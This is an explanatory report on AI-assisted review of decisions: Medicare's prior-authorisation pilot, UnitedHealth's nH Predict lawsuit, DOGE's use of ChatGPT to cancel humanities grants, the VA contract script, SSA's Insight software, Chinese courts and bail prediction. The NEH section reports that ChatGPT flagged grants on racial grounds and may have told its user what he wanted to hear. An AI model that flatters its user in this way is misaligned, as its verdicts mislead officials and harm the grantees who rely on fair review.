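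The most detailed figures on delays come from an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association. The survey covered 16 hospitals in three hospital systems, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. Hospitals reported that patients used to have these procedures within about two weeks, that approval alone now took four to eight weeks, and that they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. Hospitals are not neutral, because they lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, and Virtix's problems may have made delays worse in Washington than in other states. Even so, the reported waits for approval are far longer than the three days CMS expects.

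### Fewer procedures

The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in *JAMA* on October 26, 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises the results, and *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the underlying raw changes.

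| Procedures | Raw change, pilot states | Raw change, other states | Estimated effect of the pilot | Effect, January–March | Effect, April–June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% | −15% | −21% | −9% |
| Other procedures in the pilot | −22% | −4% | About −20% | −21% | −18% |
| Procedures CMS had planned to include but left out | −2% | +5% | Not significant | | |

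The last row is a test of whether something else, such as a shortage of doctors in the six states, caused the fall. Use of the procedures that CMS left out did not change significantly, which makes the approval requirement the likely cause. However, the raw figures imply that it fell by about 7% in the pilot states relative to the others. This could be chance, but if part of it reflects a wider trend, the pilot's true effect is somewhat smaller than the estimates.

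Accounts also differ on whose treatment the study counted. The University of Minnesota, where Neprash works, says the patients were in traditional Medicare, while Levin-Scherz says the data covered other patients too. If he is right, the effect on traditional Medicare patients was probably larger than the study found, because the rule didn't apply to the others.

Use can fall because the company refuses a request, the doctor decides that asking is not worth the trouble, or the treatment happens later. The shrinking effect on injections could reflect a backlog clearing or clinics learning what to write. Barnett, who is also a physician, said that doctors may be adapting quickly. He wondered whether the extra work was justified if it led to "relatively little change in who gets care".

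We can't tell from any of this whether the companies refused the right requests. Suppose doctors would have given 1,000 injections, 250 of them wasteful, and the pilot prevented 150. Use would fall by 15% whichever injections were prevented. If the companies identified waste perfectly, all 150 would be wasteful and no patient would miss an injection they needed. If delays and paperwork stopped injections at random, only about 38 would be wasteful, and about 112 patients would miss an injection they needed.

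As with the refused loans in the first section, nobody can observe how an untreated patient would have done with the treatment. Medicare could find out by approving a random sample of the requests that companies wanted to refuse, then comparing pain and mobility in those patients and in patients whose refusals stood. It would be cheaper to have independent doctors judge a mixture of approved and refused requests without knowing which were which, but doctors who see only the file would miss the same facts as the companies.

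A refusal can also be correct under the coverage rules and still be bad for the patient. For example, if Medicare requires six weeks of another treatment first and the file doesn't mention that treatment, the company is entitled to refuse even if the patient completed it.

### Arguments over the pilot

The case for review starts with the fee that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a financial reason to order more. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) acknowledges this incentive even while arguing against the pilot. Before 2026, Medicare did little to counter it, since staff manually reviewed less than 1% of claims. CMS has cited an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasteful.

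Unnecessary treatment can also hurt patients. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute at the University of Southern California, says prior authorisation could save money and steer patients away from treatments they don't need, but might also delay necessary care. Levin-Scherz, a physician who writes for employers that buy health insurance, thinks it can protect patients from the side effects of elective procedures that have no clear evidence behind them. He accepts that some patients might benefit from the procedures in the pilot. The question is whether a company can pick out those patients from their files better than a doctor who has examined them but earns a fee for treating them.

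CMS says it has not changed what Medicare covers or what doctors must document, and that the companies ask for the same records earlier. It hopes AI will make reviews faster, and it has considered exempting doctors with good track records. Its spokesman Alexx Pons told KFF Health News that the pilot and the government's efforts to reform private insurers' prior authorisation "serve the same goal of protecting patients and Medicare dollars".

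Critics object mainly to combining AI with payment by results. Before the launch, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, warned CMS that AI trained on outdated or biased data could lead to unfair patterns of refusals. It also saw a "clear risk" that companies paid according to refusals would deny necessary care. Without that payment, prior authorisation would still cause paperwork and delay, but the reviewer would have less to gain from a refusal.

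In May, GAO found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines in July against taking up a repeal. A month earlier, a House committee with a Republican majority had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The pilot continues under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11, 2026.

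### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Private Medicare plans have faced similar complaints for longer. The best-known complaints are about nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and in November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit. The suit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to cut off care it had promised to cover.

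The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of refusals were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients did so. News stories and social media posts often give the 90% figure as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only the refusals that were appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which don't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be well below 90%, but it could still be high.

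Across Medicare Advantage as a whole, insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those refusals, and the insurers reversed more than 80% of the ones appealed. Insurers therefore reversed at least 300,000 refusals, or nearly one in ten of all refusals. Appeals may become more common as patients start using AI to write them.

The court has not decided whether nH Predict made wrong decisions. The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach-of-contract claims continue, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the contract claims matter because the plan's documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to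 hand over internal records about whether the tool was designed to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of all affected patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). The defence, known as the filed-rate doctrine, can block claims for damages that would in effect change a regulator-approved price.

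### Whether the clinician is a real check

WISeR's main protection against a faulty AI is that a clinician must approve every refusal. The rule doesn't require anyone to check approvals, so the clinician can correct only wrong refusals, which makes sense if the main worry is patients losing care. But the clinician works for a company that earns money from refusals, and may also defer too readily to the AI's proposal after seeing it (automation bias).

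The nH Predict case suggests how an employer can weaken this kind of check. According to internal documents that Potter describes, naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, or about five hours for a projected stay of 20 days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so they had a strong reason to agree with the tool even when they thought a patient needed longer.

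Time per case is another indication. A separate lawsuit alleges that doctors at the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to refuse claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, the doctors could not have read the files, and their signatures added nothing to the system's decision.

Neither EFF's account of the CMS records nor GAO's decision gives the time WISeR's clinicians spend on each refusal. Two companies issued more than 20,000 refusals in about 60 working days, or over 330 a day. A careful review of ten minutes each would take about 55 hours a day, the work of seven full-time clinicians, whereas one clinician could sign them all in a day at one minute each. CMS could therefore learn a good deal by asking the companies how many clinicians work on refusals and for how many hours.

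Reversal rates are harder to interpret. In Texas, more than half of the initial refusals seem to have become approvals. Clinicians may have signed many bad refusals, or they may have rightly refused incomplete requests for which clinics later supplied the missing records. The share of refusals that a company reversed without new information would separate these explanations, because in those cases the clinician already had everything needed to approve the request.

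CMS's letter to Virtix is the most direct evidence that the clinician requirement may not be enough, because the agency questioned the company's pattern of refusals while the requirement was in force. But the agency only raised a question, and the released records contain no answer from Virtix.

A better test would be to give the same random sample of requests to two groups of clinicians, and show only the second group the AI's recommendations. If the first group refused 20% of the requests and the second refused 35%, the recommendations would be causing 15 extra refusals per 100 requests. Some of those might be correct, if the AI notices things that people miss, so independent doctors would need to examine them. But if the second group almost never rejected a proposed refusal, even when the independent doctors thought it was wrong, the clinicians' signatures would be a formality.

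## The US humanities endowment: a chatbot that re-judged awarded grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums, libraries and universities. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump created that January, chose the grants with ChatGPT's help. Unlike doctors in Medicare's pilot, who know about the review and can resubmit a refused request, the NEH's grantees didn't know that anyone was reviewing their awards until the cancellation letters arrived.

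Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled the cancellations unlawful on May 7, 2026. Drawing on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs the review in unusual detail for a government's internal use of AI.

### How the endowment awards a grant

Congress created the NEH in 1965 and laid down much of the process for awarding its grants. An application normally goes through four stages.

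1. A panel of experts in the field reviews it.
2. NEH staff make a recommendation.
3. The National Council on the Humanities, made up of the NEH's chair and 26 private citizens appointed by the president, makes its own recommendation.
4. The chair approves or rejects the application.

The chair must generally wait for the council's recommendation but doesn't have to follow it. Chairs have followed it more than 90% of the time. The council can let the chair decide alone on requests of $30,000 or less, and it reviews those decisions afterwards.

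The NEH rarely terminates a grant it has awarded. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and his examples involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants. He knew of no grant that the NEH had cancelled because a new administration disliked its subject.

Congress has also directed the NEH by law to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority and tribal communities, and to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. Applicants therefore had good reason to describe their projects in those terms.

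Unlike a line call in tennis, a decision on whether a translation of a Renaissance poet deserves $60,000 has no right answer. The experts had judged scholarly merit and public value, whereas DOGE's staff asked whether a project had anything to do with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Even an accurate answer to that question could not have shown that the experts had made a mistake.

### From a staff rating to a chatbot's answer

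In January 2025, executive orders required agencies to end grants connected with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff responded by rating every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, based on its connection to those subjects.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met the NEH's leaders on March 12. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or assessed humanities research before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "equality", and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

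After receiving the staff's ratings, Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those they had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each project's short description and asked whether it would "relate at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation, in under 120 characters, or about 20 words. Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term.

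ChatGPT was reviewing two human decisions: the original award and the staff's finding that the grant had nothing to do with DEI. Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into a spreadsheet alongside the staff's ratings and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations.

McDonald read some of them and objected. On April 1 he emailed Fox that where the explanation showed no link to DEI, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding". But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the NEH. By April 3, 97% of the grants active on April 1 had been cancelled, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’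 Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief by one of the organisations that sued.

The version of the letter that McMahon reproduces mentions the president's agenda and the agency's priorities but not DEI or ChatGPT. Grantees therefore had no way of knowing that a chatbot might have misunderstood their projects, and couldn't correct it. The government at first presented the court with 27 documents as the full record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. The use of ChatGPT emerged only after McMahon ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

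### What the question did to the answers

ChatGPT linked some very unlikely projects to DEI.

| Project | Reason ChatGPT gave |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
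| A new whaling exhibit around a full-size whale skeleton | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| A medical humanities course at Georgetown University | It would improve the well-being of students preparing for health careers |

Much of this happened because ChatGPT was given no definition of DEI. The term can mean hiring preferences and staff training, or any attention to a group that has suffered discrimination. ChatGPT could therefore use the broadest meaning, or react to a single word. The whaling museum had described its exhibit as "inclusive", probably meaning that all kinds of visitors would enjoy it.

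The words "at all" lowered the threshold further. Almost any project about people has some connection to culture or identity, and the required format didn't let the chatbot say that a connection was slight or that the description was too short to judge. The NEH's staff had used four ratings, which at least separated a project about racial equality from one that mentioned it in passing, while a yes-or-no answer treats the two alike.

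The format also made the explanations less useful as a check. An LLM writes its answer in order, so unless it works through the problem first, it writes "yes" before any reasons. The explanation may then only justify an answer already given, but an official can easily mistake 20 plausible words about "inclusivity" for the result of an analysis.

ChatGPT was also given only a short description of each project. Cavanaugh, who considered these descriptions thorough, confirmed that he and Fox had not looked at the applications, the projects' websites or the NEH's own reviews. ChatGPT flagged a grant to digitise old "flap books", which have moving paper parts, for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said this reason mischaracterised the grant, and a reviewer with the full file could have seen that it was a technical project.

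But giving ChatGPT the full application without changing the question might not have helped. A 40-page application is much more likely than a two-sentence summary to mention something that relates "at all" to DEI, so ChatGPT might have answered yes even more often. The full application would have helped most if ChatGPT had been asked about a project's main purpose or quality.

A slower review was feasible. Fox's spreadsheet of answers had about 1,160 rows. Reading that many applications at half an hour each would take 580 hours, or about a week for 15 people. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE wanted to move quickly so that government employees could not stall.

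### How much the chatbot's answers mattered

DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared about 40. It had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI, using a combination of the staff's ratings and ChatGPT's answers. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep. The approximate totals are therefore:

| | Cancelled | Spared | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
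| Marked as DEI | 1,057 | 0 | 100% |
| Not marked as DEI | 420 | 40 | 91% |

So not being labelled DEI gave a grant little protection. If the labelled grants had survived at the same rate as the unlabelled ones, roughly 90 more might have been kept. This estimate is crude because the two groups covered different subjects, but it suggests that the label changed the outcome for a small minority of the grants. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" after the Biden administration.

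For most grants, then, ChatGPT's main contribution was probably a written reason for a cancellation that would have happened anyway. Fox similarly testified that he used it to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI. This differs from automation bias, because Fox already wanted to find grants to cancel. He also agreed with the ChatGPT reasons that lawyers later showed him.

### Why the court ruled against the government

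McMahon gave three separate grounds for her decision.

The first doesn't depend on AI. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the chair, not to DOGE. An executive order can organise the use of existing powers but can't create new ones, and the orders on DOGE described its role as advising agency heads. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision. In response, McMahon pointed to his "it's your decision" email, the advice that DOGE had rejected and his inability to explain why some grants had survived. In the terms used here, DOGE's review was officially advisory but binding in practice.

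The second ground is freedom of speech. The NEH pays for its grantees' own work. Grantees keep the copyright, and their publications state that the views are not necessarily the NEH's. McMahon held that the government may set priorities for such a programme but may not take back an award because it dislikes the viewpoint it sees in the work. She also found that DOGE had penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration. This finding covers the cancelled grants that nobody had marked as DEI.

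The government replied that it did not have to pay for every kind of speech, and cited Supreme Court decisions that allowed it to fund some activities and not others. McMahon said those cases were different because Congress had set the limits on funding in them, whereas DOGE had punished subjects that Congress told the NEH to support.

According to McMahon, the government's motive is what counts. If officials cancel a grant because they think it expresses a view they dislike, the cancellation is unconstitutional even if they have misread the grant. That rule applies even if a history of a massacre is a subject rather than a viewpoint, and a restored Dutch house expresses no view on DEI. On this reasoning, ChatGPT's mistakes didn't help the government, and the grantees didn't need to prove them one by one.

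The third ground is equal protection, the rule that the government may not treat people differently because of race, religion, sex and similar characteristics without a very strong justification. McMahon found hundreds of grants that ChatGPT had classified as DEI solely because of one of these characteristics. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed because the film was "focused on a singular race".

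The clearest comparison is between two projects about war veterans. One was a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT's answer was yes because the series would recognise the veterans' contributions. The other brought together veterans, serving soldiers and residents of West Texas to discuss war literature, and the answer was no because the project "focuses on veterans". The government said it was cutting waste and rewarding merit, but nothing in the record suggested that the Chinese American project was more wasteful or less deserving.

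### Whose verdict it was

The government also argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step", which implies that a person had considered each one before deciding.

McMahon found that neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had kept after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it. He had copied its explanations word for word into the lists he sent to McDonald, and had done nothing to stop it from relying on race. McMahon held that the classifications were the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and acted on the answers. She noted that lawyers punished for filing citations invented by a chatbot could also have blamed the chatbot, but that most of them had accepted their punishment.

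The government's argument would probably have failed even with better evidence. Fox would have been responsible for the decisions if he had weighed every answer carefully, and even if he had accepted them all unread, because he would still have chosen to rely on them. The government would have had to show that nobody was responsible for an official act, and constitutional law leaves little room for that.

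Other organisations can also test whether human review is real by checking how often reviewers reject the machine's verdicts. If 10% of the verdicts are wrong and a reviewer who reads them properly notices half of those errors, the reviewer should reject about 50 verdicts in 1,000. A record with no rejections would mean either that the machine is far more accurate than this or that nobody is really reviewing its verdicts. In the endowment's case, the table of ChatGPT's reasons makes it hard to believe that the machine was that accurate.

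McMahon didn't forbid agencies from using AI when they review grants. An NEH chair with lawful criteria could presumably use an LLM to find grants that deserve a closer look. The chair would remain responsible for the criteria and for what happened to each grant. A later section covers rules that require a human to take part in such decisions.

### After the ruling

The court ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. It didn't order immediate payment, because claims for money owed under a federal contract generally belong in a different court. The NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). By then more than a year had passed, and some scholars had taken unpaid leave or turned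 down other work to carry out their projects.

The organisations that sued are also appealing McMahon's earlier dismissal of their claims over the closure of NEH offices and programmes. ACLS (2026) announced that the appeals court would hear arguments on May 29, 2026. This appeal doesn't concern the cancelled grants or ChatGPT, and it is separate from any government challenge to the May ruling.

In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar case, about two agencies' attempts to cancel research grants at the University of California over DEI (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, 2026). Declining a case doesn't endorse the lower court's decision, so we can infer little from this about how the Supreme Court would view McMahon's reasoning.

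### Veterans' contracts and federal regulations

DOGE staff used LLMs to second-guess other government decisions in 2025. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a script that asked an LLM which contracts were "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. ProPublica obtained the code and described it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025).

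The script marked more than 2,000 contracts. It gave the LLM only about the first 10,000 characters of each one, and the LLM misread basic facts. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The LLM was also instructed to judge whether the department's own staff could do the work, but was given no information about what those staff could do.

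As at the NEH, the AI was given only part of the file and had to apply a loosely defined test. But Lavingia said that other people were supposed to check the list before anyone cancelled a contract, and that he would never recommend acting on his code's output alone. By June 2025, ProPublica could confirm that about two dozen of the marked contracts had been cancelled, far fewer than the script had marked. That may reflect the human check, although the department disclosed little about its decisions. An inflated price is also easier to catch than a doubtful claim about DEI, because anyone can check the price in the contract.

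DOGE had larger plans for regulations, which agencies have often spent years making. In July 2025, the *Washington Post* reported on a DOGE tool meant to examine about 200,000 federal rules and select perhaps half of them for elimination by January 2026. The housing department had already used it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. One employee there said the tool had wrongly claimed in several places that the people who wrote the rules had misunderstood the law. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

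An agency can't lawfully repeal a rule just because a machine has selected it. Courts expect the agency to examine the relevant evidence and give a satisfactory explanation, a standard the Supreme Court set in 1983 in a case about the repeal of a car safety rule. A tool that picks out candidates for repeal can save staff a lot of reading, but if the agency copies the tool's reasons into its explanation, it faces the same difficulty as Fox did with his spreadsheet.

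### How verdicts change with the wording

A person would also say yes more often if asked whether a project relates "at all" to DEI than if asked whether promoting DEI is its main purpose. LLMs have the further problem that their answers can change even when a question is reworded with much the same meaning.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested this in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025) by asking several LLMs whether the ordinary meaning of a legal text covered a particular set of facts. Some American judges have consulted chatbots on such questions. The researchers varied the format of the questions and compared the answers with people's judgements. Changing the format could lead a model to a completely different conclusion. The models' agreement with people was weak to moderate and varied greatly with the model and the format.

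The study was about legal interpretation, so it doesn't show how many of the answers Fox received would have changed if he had worded his question differently. But deciding whether a project "relates to DEI" is a similar task, in which someone applies a vague term to a short description. There is no obvious reason to expect LLMs to be more consistent at it.

An organisation can measure how much its verdicts depend on the wording of its question by running the same files through several versions. The difference between the shares that two versions flag is the minimum share of files whose verdict changed. For example, if "relates at all to DEI" flags 70% of grants and "has DEI as its main purpose" flags 10%, the verdict changed on at least 60% of the grants. Two versions that flag the same share could still flag different grants, so the organisation also needs to compare the verdicts case by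 case.

The person who writes the prompt therefore has much of the power in the review, even if someone else signs the decision. At the NEH, that person was a newcomer who wanted to find grants to cancel, and the acting chair never saw the prompt. Its wording alone could have produced most of the answers, but McMahon suspected that ChatGPT might also have responded to cues about what its user wanted to hear. This tendency comes up again with employees and patients who consult chatbots about their own disputes.

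Anyone affected by such a review would need to see the exact question, the text submitted with it and the definition of any disputed term. It would also help if the organisation settled the wording before it knew which decisions each version would overturn. Otherwise an official can try several questions and keep the one that gives the result they want, and the file will contain only the machine's answer, which appears neutral.

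## Courts and benefit tribunals: software that checks judges' decisions

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) checks its own judges with software called Insight, which analyses the written decision in a disability case for about 30 specific faults, such as two findings that contradict each other. This is a much narrower check than DOGE's, which asked a chatbot one vague question about every grant. Chinese courts have gone further, with systems that warn when a ruling differs from those in similar cases. Researchers have also compared American judges' bail decisions with statistical predictions of what defendants would do if released.

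### What Insight checks

The US Social Security Administration pays disability benefits to people whose medical condition prevents them from doing substantial work and is expected to last at least a year or end in death. It receives about 2.2 million claims a year. People it turns down can ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing before one of its roughly 1,500 administrative law judges, then for a review by its Appeals Council, and after that they can go to a federal court. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts the value of a successful claim at around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus Medicare coverage.

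The result has long depended on which judge hears the case. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) says that judges' grant rates ranged from 10% to 90%, though the agency has since made them more consistent. Mistakes also delay decisions, and nearly 110,000 applicants died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final one.

A judge has to work through five questions in a fixed order.

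1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work? If so, the claim fails.
2. Does the claimant have a severe condition that will last long enough? If not, the claim fails.
3. Is the condition as serious as one of about 200 that the agency lists? If so, the claim succeeds.
4. Can the claimant still do a previous job? If so, the claim fails.
5. Can the claimant do any other work, given their age, education and experience? If so, the claim fails. Otherwise it succeeds.

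Because decisions follow this order and use standard templates, software can find each answer fairly easily. Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the text, then compares them with one another, with agency policy and with stored facts about the case. For example, if the judge relies on a rule for claimants of a certain age, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth.

Insight works from the decision and the agency's case data, and does not reassess the medical evidence. It can flag a decision in which the judge called a back injury severe and then failed to account for it, but it can't detect that the judge misread an X-ray. A decision can therefore pass every check and still deny benefits to someone who can't work.

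### Who sees the alerts

After a hearing, the judge usually gives instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision and returns it for the judge to review and sign. Staff can run Insight on the draft and fix any faults before the claimant receives the decision. If the case later reaches the Appeals Council, an analyst there can run Insight on the signed decision before recommending whether to uphold it, change it or send the case back for another hearing.

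The alerts are advisory at both stages. Insight doesn't suggest a remedy, and staff see a reminder in the interface to treat an alert as a starting point for their own analysis. A claimant can appeal but can't demand an Insight check, because the agency decides when to use the software.

In 2018 the Social Security Administration (SSA) first required decision writers to use Insight when the judge had fully granted the claim, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). The agency planned to extend the requirement to refusals. Appeals analysts could choose whether to use Insight.

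### What is known about Insight's effect

The appeals office studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts had access to Insight. Analysts who used it recorded 0.9 errors per case in the decisions they reviewed, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't, and finished cases 4.7 days sooner. Appeals judges and officers returned 12.6% of the users' cases for more work because of quality problems, compared with 21.5% of the other cases.

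Those returns went to the office's own analysts, so they don't show how often the Appeals Council sent decisions back to the hearing judges. The comparison may also overstate the software's benefit, because careful analysts may have been more likely to use it. Insight didn't work on dismissals or on decisions that granted only part of a claim, so the two sets of cases may have differed too.

In a second study, two of Insight's alerts were correct more than 86% of the time. But when the inspectors surveyed staff about the alerts as a whole, 55 of the 274 who had used Insight said the alerts were not accurate, and 71 did not find them useful.

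The SSA had hoped that checking drafts would reduce the number of decisions sent back to hearing judges. The inspectors could not tell whether it did, because the agency hadn't kept the necessary records. The agency later said that Insight could not guarantee a reduction. Five hearing sites began using the software in September 2017, a year before the rollout to all offices was complete, so the agency could have tested the effect by comparing the change in returned cases at those sites with the change elsewhere.

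Insight seems to have suited appeals staff better than the hearing-office staff who write decisions. At the appeals office, 75 users said it made them faster and 15 said it made them slower. At the hearing offices, 7 said faster and 16 said slower. One user said most alerts came after the draft was complete, so acting on them meant rewriting part of it. Penda's clinics had a similar problem when they planned to check treatment decisions at the end of the visit.

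The inspectors also found that the SSA's policy office had never reviewed the alerts. Specialists at the appeals office had defined what counted as a fault, and other teams there had checked their work. This process was far more careful than Fox's prompt about DEI, but one part of the agency was still setting the standard for another. The SSA agreed to have the policy office review the alerts.

As of April 2025, Insight was in use at both hearings and appeals, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance. Since October 2024 the federal Technology Modernization Fund has also put nearly $2 million into AI for disability claims, some of it to flag possible problems in the reasons for decisions. The fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* lists the project as active but doesn't mention Insight, so the project may involve a separate tool.

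Judges still grant claims at very different rates, and Congress encouraged the SSA Office of the Inspector General to look again at why. It did so in *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). Insight can't do much about these differences, because two judges can write flawless decisions that reach opposite results on similar claims.

### Chinese courts' warnings about unusual rulings

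Chinese courts have tried to reduce such differences directly, using software that compares a ruling, often still in draft, with earlier rulings in cases it classifies as similar. If the result is far from the usual range, such as an unusually short prison sentence, the software warns the judge and may also warn the senior judges who supervise the court's work.

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, supported these warnings in its December 2022 opinions on the use of AI in the courts. The opinions say that AI must not replace judges' decisions, however advanced it becomes, that judges remain responsible for their rulings, and that users may decline the AI's help. But they also list deviation warnings among the tools for managing courts and allow AI's results to inform the supervision of judges. A supervisor may therefore be able to act on a warning that the judge has rejected.

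The requirements for departing from an earlier ruling depend on that ruling's status. Under 2020 guidance on similar cases from China's Supreme People's Court, judges should follow the court's officially selected "guiding cases" unless a newer law or guiding case has superseded them. Other similar rulings are for reference only. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judge must explain in the ruling whether they followed it and why.

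In July 2022, the *South China Morning Post* reported a stricter system in which judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. That is hard to reconcile with the right to decline AI's help, which the Supreme People's Court announced five months later, though practice may differ between courts.

In *Automating Fairness?*, a 2021 study of AI in Chinese courts, Stern, Liebman and colleagues warned that these systems could weaken judges' authority, and noted that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. Judges who depart from the usual result may have to justify it to senior judges who influence their careers, which gives them a reason to conform. The strength of this pressure is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing rulings in courts that adopted the warnings with rulings in courts that had not yet done so.

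### Judges compared with predictions

The Chinese systems compare a ruling with other judges' rulings. In bail cases, researchers can instead check whether released defendants return to court and avoid being arrested again.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on bail cases from New York City and estimated the effects of using its predictions to decide whom to release. Using it could have reduced crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

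The law allowed these judges to consider only a narrow set of risks, so few of their legitimate aims were missing from the model. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, so the near-random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges, explained in the first section, could not show how those defendants would have behaved if released. For them, the researchers repeated the calculation under different assumptions about what the judges might have known.

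Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out in their 2026 review that stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk defendants accused of minor offences and too harsh with low-risk defendants accused of serious ones.

Ashesh Rambachan's 2024 paper, *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used the same data to test whether judges' private information could explain their decisions. If a judge correctly uses everything they learn in the courtroom and jails everyone whose risk is above some threshold, then everyone they release must have a risk below that threshold and everyone they jail must have a risk above it.

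- **Group A.** Of the defendants the judge releases from this group, 35% miss court or reoffend. The judge's threshold must be at least 35%.
- **Group B.** The judge jails 40% of this group. Another 6% of the group go free and then miss court or reoffend.

A more lenient judge receives the same mix of defendants from Group B but jails only 5% of them, and 10% of the group go free and then miss court or reoffend. Even if all of the jailed 5% would have done the same, the total for Group B can't exceed 15%. The stricter judge's released defendants account for 6 of those 15 percentage points, which leaves at most 9 for the 40% of the group that the stricter judge jailed. So at most 9 / 40 = 22.5% of the people jailed would have missed court or reoffended, and the stricter judge's threshold must be no higher than that.

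No threshold can be both at least 35% and at most 22.5%, so the judge must have misjudged the risk in at least one group, whatever they saw in the courtroom. This follows only if the judge has no other reason to treat the groups differently. A judge who tries to avoid jailing parents of young children could reasonably accept more risk in a group with many parents.

Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. The other judges may have made mistakes that the test couldn't detect. Letting a model decide only the kinds of cases where judges made these mistakes would have improved results. If the model had decided every case, results might have been better or worse, depending on how one weighs jailing people against preventing crime.

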